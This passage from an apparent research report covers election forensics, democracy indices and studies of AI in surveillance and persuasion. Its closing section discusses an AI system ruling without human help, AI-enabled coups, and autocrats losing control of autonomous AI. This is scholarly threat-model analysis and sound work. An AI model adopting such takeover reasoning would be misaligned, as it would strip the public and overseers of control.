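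Not everyone has a firm private opinion to hide or reveal. Wedeen later studied Syrians' ambivalence during the uprising that began in 2011, the subject of MERIP's *Ambivalence and Desire in Revolutionary Syria* (2020). Levada's question about Putin allows only yes or no, so a respondent who is relieved about his pension and worried about his son in the army has to choose. He is not lying when he says yes, but he might say no a month later.

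Fieldwork cannot show how common pretence is, because the people who share political jokes with a foreign researcher are probably bolder or more discontented than their neighbours. Surveys miss the people who refuse to take part. In June 2022 only 43% of the people approached cooperated, down from 54% a year earlier. If 84% of those who answered supported Putin, they made up about 36% of everyone approached, and the views of the 57% who did not take part are unknown. People refuse surveys in democracies too, often because they are busy, but a list experiment cannot correct for those who refuse out of fear, because it only covers people who take part.

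A survey about support also doesn't measure what people would do if others acted first, which matters most in Kuran's model. Suppose 80% of a country sincerely supports its ruler. If most of them support him only mildly and would not go out in the cold to defend him, the other 20% may be enough to bring him down.

### What a ruler saves by not persuading anyone

A ruler who wants only outward obedience can do without much of the expensive propaganda about his competence that Guriev and Treisman's informational autocrat depends on. His subjects, like Havel's greengrocer and the woman who walks past his shop, also help keep up the display of obedience without pay. The display still costs money, because somebody has to print the posters, fill the stadiums and notice who stayed at home. Assad's cult took a substantial share of a small budget.

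When everyone displays the same sign, the ruler also cannot distinguish a town that is about to revolt from one that is not. This is the dictator's dilemma. He can commission secret polls, as the Kremlin does, and he could even run list experiments. But these would give him only an average, and the averages in towns A and B, 4.6 and 4.5, are too close to distinguish them.

People who only pretend to be loyal are also unreliable in a crisis. Hafez al-Assad's son Bashar inherited the presidency and the leader cult in 2000, and kept power through more than a decade of civil war with a great deal of violence and foreign help. When rebels advanced in late 2024, his army largely stopped fighting and the government fell in less than two weeks. Exhaustion, unpaid soldiers and distracted allies probably explain more of the collapse than insincerity does, but few of the people who had cheered for the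 family came out to defend it.

Kuran argues that sincere supporters behaved differently in Iran, where those who privately preferred the Shah most strongly stayed with him longest, some at great risk even after he had gone. Suppose that in town B the ruler wins over the one person whose threshold is 3, so that she will never protest. The first three people still come out, but the next person will join only after four others have, so the protest stops. Persuading her is enough to save the government, but the ruler can't know who she is, so he would have to persuade many residents to be reasonably sure of including her.

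## Election forensics and democracy indices

Russia's election commission publishes results for individual polling stations, including those where officials have probably falsified them. Researchers in election forensics search these figures for signs of fraud. Their methods don't rely on answers from frightened people, as polls do, but each test requires an assumption about what honest results look like.

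### Digits

If a party gets a few hundred votes at each polling station, the last digit of each count is a matter of chance, so each digit should appear there about 10% of the time. People who make up numbers do not produce this even spread. In *What the Numbers Say* (2012), Bernd Beber and Alexandra Scacco drew on laboratory experiments in which people who tried to invent random numbers favoured some digits, repeated digits too rarely and too often put neighbouring digits such as 4 and 5 side by side. They found suspicious patterns in the presidential elections of Nigeria in 2003 and Senegal in 2007.

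The last-digit test detects only numbers that somebody wrote down without counting. If officials add 300 ballots to a box and then count everything carefully, the last digit is as random as before. The test can also raise false alarms. Kobak, Shpilkin and Pshenichnikov (2014), in *Integer percentages as electoral falsification fingerprints*, point out that officials may round their figures during an exhausting count, which is illegal but need not favour anyone.

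Other researchers have used Benford's law, which describes the first digits of many collections of numbers. It gives the digit *d* a probability of log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), so about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. But the law works best when the numbers range from tens to many thousands. If every polling station has about 1,000 voters and the winner gets between 300 and 600 votes at each, none of the winner's counts begins with 1, even if the election is honest.

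Some researchers therefore tested the second digit instead. In *Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud* (2011), Joseph Deckert, Mikhail Myagkov and Peter Ordeshook tried the law on simulated elections and on real ones whose honesty they could judge from other evidence. It separated fair elections from fraudulent ones about as well as chance. In *It's not the voting that's democracy, it's the counting* (2012), Klimek, Yegorov and colleagues note that no theory connects particular kinds of fraud to particular patterns of digits.

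### Turnout and vote share

Ballot stuffing leaves a more specific trace, because extra ballots for the ruling party raise both turnout and that party's share of the vote. Klimek and colleagues plotted one against the other for 12 elections in 11 countries. In most of them, the voting areas formed one rounded cluster. In Russia and Uganda, the cluster was smeared towards the corner where turnout and the winner's share both reach 100%, and a second cluster appeared in that corner.

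They modelled this with two kinds of fraud. In incremental fraud, officials add some ballots for the winner and take some votes from the other parties. In extreme fraud, they give the winner almost every vote, including those of people who stayed at home. The table shows how common each kind had to be for the model to reproduce the real results.

| Election | Areas with incremental fraud | Areas with extreme fraud |
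|---|---|---|
| Russia, 2011 | 64% | 3.3% |
| Russia, 2012 | 39% | 2.1% |
| Uganda | 49% | 1.1% |
| Switzerland | 0% | 0% |

These are shares of areas, not votes, so the 64% does not mean that most of United Russia's votes in 2011 were fraudulent. The evidence of extreme fraud is harder to explain innocently, because about 3,000 areas with more than two million voters reported nearly full turnout and 100% support for United Russia that year.

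A smeared cluster can have causes other than fraud. Canada's results formed two clusters because Quebec gave the winning Conservatives far fewer votes than most other provinces. Finland's results spread out in two directions, apparently because a populist party had mobilised voters. The model still estimated almost no fraud in either country, but Klimek and colleagues accept that such differences could affect their estimate of incremental fraud.

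### Round percentages

Russian polling stations report ballot counts, but their superiors are likely to judge them by percentages. An official with 974 registered voters who wants a turnout of 70% has to report that 682 people voted. The number 682 looks random, so a test of last digits would miss it.

Kobak and colleagues looked for whole percentages in seven Russian elections between 2000 and 2012. They counted the polling stations where turnout or the winner's share was within 0.05 percentage points of a whole number. By chance, each figure should be that close about 10% of the time, so at least one of them should be at about 1 − 0.9² = 19% of stations. Because small stations distort this calculation, the researchers also simulated each election 10,000 times.

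In 2000 and 2003 the actual number of such stations was within the range expected by chance. From 2004 onwards it was higher than in any of the 10,000 simulations. The excess was around 1,000 stations, rising to almost 2,000 in 2008. It was concentrated in certain regions and hardly changed when the researchers left out stations with round numbers of ballots. They found no similar excess at half percentages.

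Of all the statistical tests, this one produces the results that are hardest to explain without fraud, since voters have no reason to prefer a turnout of 70% to one of 70.4%. But it does not reliably measure the amount of fraud. Even 2,000 stations are only about 2% of Russia's total, and the test does not detect an official who invents a turnout of 70.4%.

The pattern continued in 2026. According to Actualno's *Методика на изборни измами* (2026), the analyst Ivan Shukshin found that unusually many polling stations reported a turnout of exactly 30% on the first day, 40% on the second and 85% on the third. In one part of Dagestan, neighbouring stations reported turnouts that matched to a hundredth of a percentage point.

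### Mexico's altered tally sheets

In *The Fingerprints of Fraud* (2019), Francisco Cantú looked for physical traces of fraud in Mexico's 1988 election. The ballots had been burned, but the tally sheets survived. He trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to recognise altered figures in images of the sheets. It found blatant alterations on about a third of the more than 50,000 sheets.

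Tired officials also alter tally sheets to correct honest mistakes. But Cantú found more alterations at polling stations where the opposition had no representative, and in states whose governors had experience running elections at the local level. Honest mistakes might be somewhat more common in remote places without opposition representatives, but they have no obvious connection with a governor's career. This is good evidence of organised fraud. It does not show that Salinas would have lost an honest count, because we cannot tell from an altered sheet how many votes the alteration added or removed.

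### Shpilkin's method in four precincts

The best-known estimates of fraud in Russia use the method of Sergei Shpilkin, a physicist who began analysing the country's elections in 2007. He built on the work of an American diplomat, John Brady Kiesling, who had studied how each candidate's vote varied with turnout. Shpilkin assumes that the ratio between the parties' votes should stay the same whatever the turnout.

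The table shows four invented precincts with 1,000 registered voters each. Officials count honestly in A and B. They add 200 ballots for the ruling party in C and 400 in D.

| Precinct | Ruling party | Other parties | Turnout | Ruling party's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 126 | 234 | 36% | 35% |
| B | 140 | 260 | 40% | 35% |
| C | 340 | 260 | 60% | 57% |
| D | 540 | 260 | 80% | 68% |
| Total | 1,146 | 1,014 | 54% | 53% |

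An analyst who sees only these figures starts with precincts A and B, where the ruling party's share does not rise with turnout. There, the party gets 35 votes for every 65 that go to the others. Assuming that officials counted the other parties' votes correctly everywhere, the analyst applies that ratio to their 1,014 votes and expects the ruling party to have 1,014 × 35/65 = 546. It officially has 1,146, so 600 votes are suspect, which is exactly the number that officials added.

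The method is less accurate when officials move votes instead of adding them. If they transfer 100 votes in precinct B from the other parties to the ruling party, turnout stays at 40% and the result becomes 240 to 160. The analyst then expects only 86 votes for the ruling party and counts 154 as suspect, although officials moved only 100. If the analyst treats the precinct as honest because its turnout is low, he overestimates the ruling party's true support everywhere else.

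### Russia's 2026 election

Khairutdinov (2026), in *About 60% of Paper Votes for United Russia Might be Fabricated*, applied Shpilkin's method to the September Duma election when 94% of the count had been published. Officially, United Russia had 58% of the vote. At stations with a turnout of 20–29%, where the party's share did not yet rise with turnout, it had about 35%. The method identified 18.4 million of United Russia's 30 million paper votes as suspect.

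Simple arithmetic gives a rough check on these figures. If 30 million votes were 58% of the paper total, the other parties had about 21.7 million. If United Russia's real share was 35%, it had 11.7 million real votes (21.7 million × 35/65) and 18.3 million suspect ones. Removing the suspect votes would cut its vote count by 61% but its share by only 23 percentage points, because the total would also shrink.

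Other analysts got similar results. The Insider's *Novaya Gazeta Europe analysis shows Putin's party would have won only 34%* reports that Novaya Gazeta Europe put United Russia's real share at about 34%. Actualno's *Руски анализатор видя 55% измама в гласовете за партията на Путин* reports that Boris Ovchinnikov estimated from the first 20,000 published protocols that about 55% of the party's votes were false. That would leave it with about 38%. But these estimates use the same official data and similar reasoning, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. Shukshin (2026), in *Here's How We Know Russia's Elections Were Fixed*, estimates 9 million to 18 million false votes.

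Opinion polls provide a partial check. A week before the vote, the state pollster VTsIOM put United Russia at 37.4% and another pollster, FOM, at 33%, according to Világgazdaság's *A Kreml várakozásait is felülmúlta Putyin pártja* (2026). Such ratings often include undecided people, in which case the party's share among actual voters would be higher. Exit polls put it at 49.4% and 52.8%, though some voters may have been afraid to tell an interviewer they had chosen another party.

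A comparison between two precincts in the same Moscow school does not depend on Shpilkin's assumption. Observers were present at precinct 857, but a journalist reported that officials had kept the observer out of precinct 871.

| Candidate's party | Votes in precinct 857 | Votes in precinct 871 |
|---|---|---|
| United Russia | 90 | 675 |
| Communist Party | 125 | 24 |
| Greens | 102 | 8 |

People who vote in the same building mostly live near one another, so differences between neighbourhoods are unlikely to explain this. Researchers assigned observers at random in Moscow in 2011, but nobody did so here, and journalists presumably chose this pair because it was so striking. The comparison is strong evidence about precinct 871, but it cannot be used to estimate fraud across the city.

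In Moscow, officials seem to have switched votes from one party to another. Shukshin examined 73 changes to the published figures there and found only such switches, with no ballot stuffing. Not all of the switches helped United Russia. Actualno reports that a revised protocol in the Mozhaisky district moved 1,000 votes away from United Russia at four polling stations, with 500 each going to A Just Russia and the Communists. Another analyst, Stanislav Andreychuk, said that 60,000 votes for A Just Russia appeared on 21 September, exactly the number it needed to reach the 5% threshold.

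### Can innocent differences look like fraud?

Precinct C, with its turnout of 60%, could be an honest village where more people vote and more of them like the government. Shpilkin's method would then count 200 real votes as false. Vladimir Churov, then head of Russia's election commission, and his co-authors similarly argued that the odd shape of the turnout figures came from mixing urban and rural stations, which were different groups.

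The mathematician Alexander Shen, in *Elections and statistics* (2012), replies that the same pattern appeared inside Moscow, which has almost no villages. Some of the city's stations had electronic ballot scanners, which make it harder to stuff a box or change a total. Voters learned of the scanners only when they arrived, so the scanners should have had little effect on turnout. Yet stations without them reported higher turnout, even when compared with scanner-equipped stations in the same or similar districts.

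He also points to earlier elections. In the 1995 parliamentary election, turnout across Moscow's 121 districts formed an almost perfect bell curve, according to *Elections in Russia, 1991-2008*. A permanent difference between groups of voters should have been visible then too. No mixture of towns and villages can explain the peaks at round percentages either.

Another possible explanation is that local officials mobilise lazy supporters of the government. One commentator Shen discusses, who organised catering at polling stations in St Petersburg in 1997, recalled that turnout was three times as high where voters could buy cheap vodka and a sandwich as where they could get only tea and buns. But Shen observes that this would explain the pattern only if cheap vodka had no appeal to supporters of the other parties, including the Communists.

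These replies make a strong case for large-scale fraud, but they do not prove the 35% figure. Support for the government does vary from place to place. In Akademgorodok, a district of scientists and students in Novosibirsk, United Russia failed to come first in the party vote at three stations in 2026, according to Meduza's *In 2024, Vladimir Putin lost a polling station in this Siberian science* (2026). If officials count honestly mainly in places like this, the stations with honest counts are not typical of Russia, and the party's true share is higher than 35%.

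There are also fewer honest polling stations to use as a baseline. Meduza's *Proof that Russia's 2026 State Duma elections were the dirtiest parliamentary elections* (2026) reports that in 2021 most stations formed a core with a turnout of 35–40% and about 30% of the vote for United Russia. By 2026 the core was much smaller, and United Russia's share in it had risen to about 35%. In the 2024 presidential election there was no core, and Meduza concluded that nobody could estimate the number of stolen votes. Leonid Volkov, an exiled opposition politician, objects that the method no longer works in such conditions, according to Meduza's *Russian state officials say ruling party United Russia won 58%* (2026).

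Online voting makes the problem worse because analysts cannot compare high-turnout and low-turnout polling stations when votes are not tied to a station. About 80% of Moscow's votes were electronic, and officials published them without a breakdown by polling station, so Khairutdinov left the city out, along with the online votes in 32 other regions. Turnout on the federal platform was 90.87% of those who had registered, according to UNN's *State Duma elections*.

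### How V-Dem scores a country

Forensic tests examine the count, while democracy indices are meant to cover the whole political system. V-Dem relies on more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. Several of them rate each country on questions such as how free the press is or how far the legislature can restrain the government. Experts differ in how harshly they rate, so V-Dem also has them rate invented countries. A statistical model uses these and other overlapping ratings to put everyone's answers on a common scale.

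V-Dem then combines the answers into indices from 0 to 1. Its Liberal Democracy Index is

¼*E*^1.585 + ¼*L* + ½*E*^1.585 × *L*,

where *E* measures electoral democracy, including freedom of speech and association, and *L* measures civil liberties and the checks on the executive. If *E* stays at 0.8 while *L* falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the index drops from 0.72 to 0.54. A country can therefore lose a great deal of its score without any change in its elections.

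A country counts as a democracy if *E* is above 0.5 and experts consider its elections multiparty, free and fair. A liberal democracy also needs an *L* above 0.8 and good ratings for transparent laws and access to justice. The table gives Nord and colleagues' count of countries in each regime category at the end of 2025.

| Regime | Countries | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | 31 | 7% |
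| Electoral democracy | 56 | 19% |
| Electoral autocracy | 57 | 46% |
| Closed autocracy | 35 | 28% |

V-Dem counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies, but it is unsure about 21 countries because they are so close to the line between the two. One is Mexico, which it places just on the autocratic side. The number of democracies could be from 74 to 95, so the data do not firmly establish that autocracies are in the majority.

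The size of the decline also depends on how countries are averaged. When every country counts equally, democracy is back to its 1995 level. When countries are weighted by population, it is back to its 1978 level, largely because India's score has fallen. Nord and colleagues prefer the population-weighted average because it describes the experience of the average person.

### Have the experts become gloomier?

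Andrew Little and Anne Meng challenged this picture in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They looked at indicators that need little judgement, such as how often incumbents lose elections and by how much, and found little sign of a global decline over the previous decade. They considered coder bias as one possible explanation. News about dying democracies may make experts more pessimistic, so that they rate the same behaviour lower than they would have ten years earlier. They did not claim to have proved this, and they allowed that rulers might be undermining democracy in ways that only an expert would notice.

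Carl Henrik Knutsen and a large group of V-Dem researchers replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that the supposedly objective indicators cover only a small part of democracy and that the evidence for growing bias is weak. Hungary illustrates the first point. It looked like a democracy in April 2026 when judged by whether incumbents can lose, but this indicator does not measure how Orbán rewrote the rules in his favour over 16 years.

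The critics are still right that nobody can check a press freedom rating the way they can check an election result. V-Dem's case would be stronger if the experts' ratings predicted events anyone can observe, such as arrests of journalists or changes to electoral law.

### The United States

In March 2026 V-Dem moved the United States from liberal to electoral democracy, its first time outside the top category in over 50 years. Liberal democracies contained 600 million people after the change, and would have contained about 940 million if the United States had still been one of them. Nord and colleagues report that the score for legislative constraints on the president lost a third of its value in 2025, falling to its lowest point in over 100 years. They found the electoral parts of democracy stable "for now".

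This pattern is some evidence against simple coder bias, since experts who were merely gloomy about Donald Trump would probably have marked down elections too. But Congress's deference to a president of its own party is hard to rate, because one expert may see a legislature that has given up its powers where another sees a majority that agrees with the president. The overall score is back to its level of 1965, when many Black southerners still could not vote, so very different faults can produce the same score.

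Some scholars' assessments of the United States have been harsher than its index scores. In March 2025 Staffan Lindberg, V-Dem's founding director, told CBC News that the country would not score as a democracy in the next year's data if things continued as they were, but a year later it still scored as one. In *The Price of American Authoritarianism* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), Levitsky, Way and Daniel Ziblatt argued that the country had already become competitive authoritarian, though they thought it could recover.

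This disagreement is partly about definitions, because a country can count votes honestly and still fail Levitsky and Way's test if its government uses prosecutors, tax officials and regulators to punish critics.

Others think the danger is exaggerated. The political scientist Kurt Weyland argued in *Democracy's Resilience to Populism's Threat* (2024) that populist leaders destroy democracy only where institutions are already weak and an unusual opportunity, such as a crisis they can solve, gives them overwhelming support. He judged that the United States met neither condition, but he wrote before Trump's second term. Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, has repeatedly criticised predictions of democracy's death as alarmist and argued that constitutional checks still work. Court rulings against the administration support his view if officials obey them.

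The midterm elections on 3 November 2026 will provide new evidence but may not settle the question. If the Democrats win the House of Representatives, the result will show that the opposition can still win, but this is also true in competitive authoritarian regimes. If they lose, the result alone will not show whether voters preferred the Republicans or the contest was unfair. Better evidence will come from whether the government obstructs candidates and donors before the vote and whether officials certify results that go against it.

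### Control before polling day

Forensic tests cover mainly one of Schedler's seven links, the integrity of the count. Singapore could probably pass all the tests, although its government shapes the districts, the newspapers and the supply of candidates. The tests would also not detect Hungary's bonus for the winning party, because it affects how votes are converted into seats.

Even the estimate of 35% for United Russia only describes an honest count of an election with a restricted list of parties. The court had removed Yabloko in August, and the precinct data cannot show how many people would have voted for it. The estimate therefore does not measure how United Russia would do in a free election.

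The experts who score democracy indices can take account of a banned party or a captured television station, which is the main reason to use the indices. But the earlier and more quietly a ruler interferes, the more the score depends on the experts' judgement. Analysts can record some early interference directly, for instance by listing who tried to stand, who was refused and on what grounds, but such a list omits politicians who never tried because they knew what would happen.

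## Studies of what AI systems change for human rulers

A ruler who manages elections needs people to watch his opponents, spread his message and carry out his orders. AI systems can do some of this work, and researchers have begun to measure how much difference they make. Much of the evidence on surveillance comes from China, while the main experiments on persuasion took place in democracies.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

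In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinese police used facial recognition in the 2010s. They combined records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats with 28,023 contracts between AI companies and security agencies. One contract required a system covering at least 30 million people. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below the province) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of the technology there rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

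It is harder to tell whether the software prevented protests. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition look like a cause of unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore identified the weather conditions in which protests were most likely, especially on days with unrest elsewhere in China. They then checked whether the same conditions led to less unrest where police already had more of the software.

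In a prefecture with an average amount of software, a one-standard-deviation rise in protest-friendly weather increased unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where police had one standard deviation more software, the same weather increased unrest by 0.69 standard deviations, a quarter less. Software and cameras together reduced the effect of the weather by at least half, but cameras alone made no detectable difference.

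AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies also had no detectable effect. This makes it less likely that the result simply reflects better government in prefectures with more police software. But prefectures did not get the software at random, and the quarter reduction is statistically significant only at the 10% level in some versions of the analysis. In average weather the software hardly affected unrest. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

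The purchases also had an economic benefit. Within two years of its first security contract after a period of unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, including products for commercial customers. In Guriev and Treisman's budget model, money spent on control is lost to the public. Here some of it supported a growing industry, which makes the net cost of control lower than the police budget.

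### Surveillance in Moscow and Xinjiang

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems using audits, procurement notices, press investigations and other documents. It describes newer uses of surveillance than the Chinese study covers, but does not measure the systems' effects.

The Moscow metro introduced the facial recognition system Sfera to let passengers pay with their faces. By 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Past protesters also reported that police arrested them ahead of major holidays, before any protest had begun.

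That is few arrests for a city of Moscow's size, but under Kuran's model a few might be enough. In the invented town B, ten people protest because one of them is willing to start alone. If the police arrest that person in the morning, the other nine stay at home. Cameras can help a ruler find that person by showing who came out first at the last protest.

In Xinjiang, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform combines biometric, medical, location and other data on the Uyghur minority. Its cameras use advanced image recognition, but investigators found that simple rules determined whom the authorities detained. Much of the platform's usefulness comes from joining databases, because a government willing to lock up large numbers of harmless people does not need accurate predictions.

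Sania and colleagues found some of the same features in democracies, including widely shared data and weak oversight. Amsterdam dismantled one of the six systems, used to detect welfare fraud, after audits found bias. The researchers examined only features that help authoritarian rule and left those that restrain it for later work, so their comparison cannot show that such systems are equally dangerous everywhere.

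Surveillance can also deter people who only believe it works. According to *Global AI Ethics* (2019), the Chinese government routinely exaggerated what its technology could do. Police smart glasses could identify only people who stood still for several seconds, and people sorted photographs by hand for the famous billboards that showed jaywalkers' faces. Some of the effect in the Chinese study may therefore have come from the technology's reputation. But cameras are the visible part of the system, and they did not reduce unrest on their own.

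Censorship now takes less human labor too. Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, write that thousands of Communist Party and police workers once did most of China's online censorship by hand. By 2021 deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, was assisting these workers and sometimes replacing them. Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz do not say how many workers it replaced.

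### Arguing with a machine

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding comparison of human and AI persuasion so far. It reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The table compares the results with those of a chat about a neutral topic.

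| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | How much larger the AI's effect was |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many then spent another eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them, and it still beat them.

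The AI's main advantage was speed. It answered almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37 without those limits. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up.

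An earlier study, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), found no such advantage. In two experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as videos, including real campaign advertisements. The study used older models and compared chatbot conversations with videos rather than with other conversations. Its chatbots wrote a median of fewer than 300 words per conversation, about as many as the newer AI wrote in one reply. If the newer AI's advantage comes from the amount of information it gives, these chatbots probably wrote too little to show it.

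Most of the change in opinion fades. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36–42% of the initial effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted 2,782 of their participants after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

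AI can also get people to act. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more, and those who talked to professional canvassers gave about 7p more. In two experiments reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

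In the petition experiments, the methods that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Getting existing supporters to act could be useful to a ruler who has enough supporters but struggles to get them to the polls. However, signing a petition takes less effort than voting, and the participants were already being paid for their attention.

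### From a changed opinion to a changed election

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which chatbots argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election or the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The chatbots had larger effects on people's preferences than television and online advertisements usually have. But participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects may not carry over to real political settings.

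None of these experiments measured a change in an election result. A rise of ten points on a scale of agreement does not mean that ten in a hundred voters switched sides. Even if it did, most voters would never have the conversation. If, to use invented numbers, 5% of voters talked to a campaign's chatbot and it changed the vote of one in ten of them, it would change 0.5% of all votes. If only 14% of that effect lasted until polling day, it would change 0.07%.

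Chen and colleagues, who tried to include the cost of getting people's attention, estimated that a chatbot campaign would spend $48–74 for each voter it persuaded, compared with about $100 for a conventional campaign. Conventional campaigns were still much easier to expand, because a campaign can buy more advertising but cannot easily get millions of people to chat with a bot.

A ruler who controlled the chatbots that people already use would not have this problem, but users who think the state is reading their conversations may avoid politics or pretend to agree. Experiments with British and American volunteers cannot show how often this would happen.

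### Which jobs AI has taken over

The best evidence on staffing comes from the Chinese police. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired significantly fewer people a year after buying facial recognition. A larger share of the recruits went into desk jobs, presumably to check the software's results. The whole force may not have shrunk, however, and police officers still have to make the arrests.

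AI can also do most of an official's work while the official keeps the formal authority. The Israeli military used a system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza, and said that analysts checked each target against legal criteria. But Sania and colleagues cite press investigations reporting that analysts spent only 20 seconds on a target, confirming that it was a man. If those reports are right, the human check was close to a façade, even though Israel is not an autocracy.

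These studies document AI replacing some patrol officers and censors, but not governors, judges or the soldiers a ruler would need in a revolt. Claims that rulers could soon do without such people are therefore projections. Facial recognition at protests also does little to protect a ruler from a coup led by a general.

Russia's 2026 election suggests that managing a vote still takes a lot of human labour. The authorities still relied on managers and teachers to check who had voted, despite facial recognition in the Moscow metro and widespread online voting.

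### Can AI mislead a ruler?

Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI may make an autocrat's information worse. A system that learns from censored news and from what frightened people say in public will leave out what the censors removed and what people were afraid to say. The ruler may trust its answers more than a flatterer's, because a machine seems to have no reason to flatter him.

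The invented towns show how this could happen. A ruler might train a system to predict unrest from past protests. In town C, everyone is ready to join as soon as one other person protests, but nobody has ever protested. The system would therefore rate C as the calmest town in the country, and ten more years of the same data would increase its confidence in that rating without making it more accurate.

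This objection applies more to software that predicts what people think, which depends on their honesty, than to software that recognises faces at a protest. The Chinese results are therefore compatible with the theory, since police can identify protesters without learning why they protested.

Rulers can also limit the damage. Karpa and colleagues point out that a government that censors everything depends for information on regional officials and security services, which may shape their reports to suit themselves. China's censors have therefore left much online criticism in place and concentrated on posts that could lead to collective action. AI that sorts posts more precisely could help the government keep learning from that criticism.

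Facial recognition could still deprive national leaders of another source of information by suppressing local protests, which can alert them to bad local government. The buyers in the Chinese study were local agencies, which may prefer that national leaders not hear about such problems. Beraja and colleagues measured unrest, not what leaders knew, so their results cannot show whether leaders became better or worse informed.

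### Can a ruler rely on AI to obey?

Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that authoritarian states are as likely as democracies to lose control of autonomous AI. Laws work partly by threatening people with punishment, which software does not fear. The same reasoning applies to rewards, since a ruler cannot win an AI agent's loyalty with a ministry or a seat in parliament. Veitch's argument is a legal one, and he does not test it against data on how AI agents behave.

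The surveillance studies provide little evidence about whether AI systems obey, because software that only matches faces or flags records has few opportunities to disobey. Studies of chatbots provide some evidence. In an experiment that began in August 2025, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that four models carried out their assigned persuasion in every conversation. But the models were arguing about immigration and the minimum wage, so the result does not show that they would help to rig an election, or that an agent with more freedom would follow orders.

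A ruler also depends on the companies that supply his AI. Hackenburg and colleagues note that whoever builds a persuasive model can decide which positions it will argue for. A ruler who relied on one foreign supplier would give that company leverage over him, and he could not arrest its directors. China's security agencies avoided this by buying facial recognition from 1,095 domestic companies.

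## Where an AI controller would differ from an authoritarian regime

A ruler who buys his AI from a company still has to worry about generals, governors and foreign creditors. Whether an AI controller would have similar worries depends mainly on how much it could do without human help, so three cases are best considered separately.

In the first case, a human ruler uses loyal AI systems as soldiers, police and officials. A person still makes the decisions, so this ruler is not an AI controller, though most published scenarios are about someone like him. In the second, an AI system makes the decisions but depends on people to mine metals, make chips and keep power stations running. In the third, machines do that work too, so the controller could keep operating through a general strike.

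The table lists six things that façade institutions do for human autocrats, with a judgement on whether an AI controller would still need each one. Nobody has observed an AI controller, so the last two columns are inferences from why human rulers need these things.

| What the institutions do | Human ruler with loyal AI | AI that depends on people | AI that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display strength | Some need, because human rivals remain | Useful only if people know it rules | Hardly any need |
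| Gather information | Needed for policy more than for survival | Needed, because strikes could stop it | Needed only if its goals involve what people want |
| Share out spoils | Only among the few people he still needs | Needed for engineers, miners and electricians | No need |
| Bind allies | Needed if anyone else can switch off or retrain the AI | Needed | No human allies, but perhaps other AI systems |
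| Satisfy foreigners | Needed while other states can reward or punish him | Needed on the same condition | Needed only while a rival could threaten it |
| Avoid revolt | Less need, if machines can stop one cheaply | Needed | No need |

An AI that needed nobody would have little reason to create a parliament. It might still keep one that already existed, since doing so would take almost no effort.

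### Soldiers, officials and taxpayers

Autocrats need people's labour even when they do not need their votes. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this need does at least as much as elections to make governments serve their citizens. A state that wants skilled workers and motivated soldiers has reason to build schools and extend political rights. It also has to avoid antagonising its soldiers and police, who can overthrow it, stand aside while others do, or refuse orders. If taxes on AI profits paid for the state and machines did the policing, a government would lose most of these incentives.

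Their historical evidence comes from states that depend on oil revenue. Such states need less from their citizens and tend to give them less say, which fits Gandhi and Przeworski's finding that rulers who relied on mineral exports allowed fewer parties. But oil states still have human armies, and their rulers spend much of the oil money on keeping officers and other powerful people loyal. The comparison therefore supports the claim about taxpayers much better than the claim about soldiers.

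*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought, argues that military and political leaders could replace their staff, including soldiers, with AI systems loyal to one person. Strikes and civil disobedience would then achieve little, because the ruler could replace the strikers. After taking power, he could also replace the human allies who helped him. He would then have no ruling coalition, and so no use for a parliament like Egypt's or Jordan's, where ambitious people competed for contracts and immunity.

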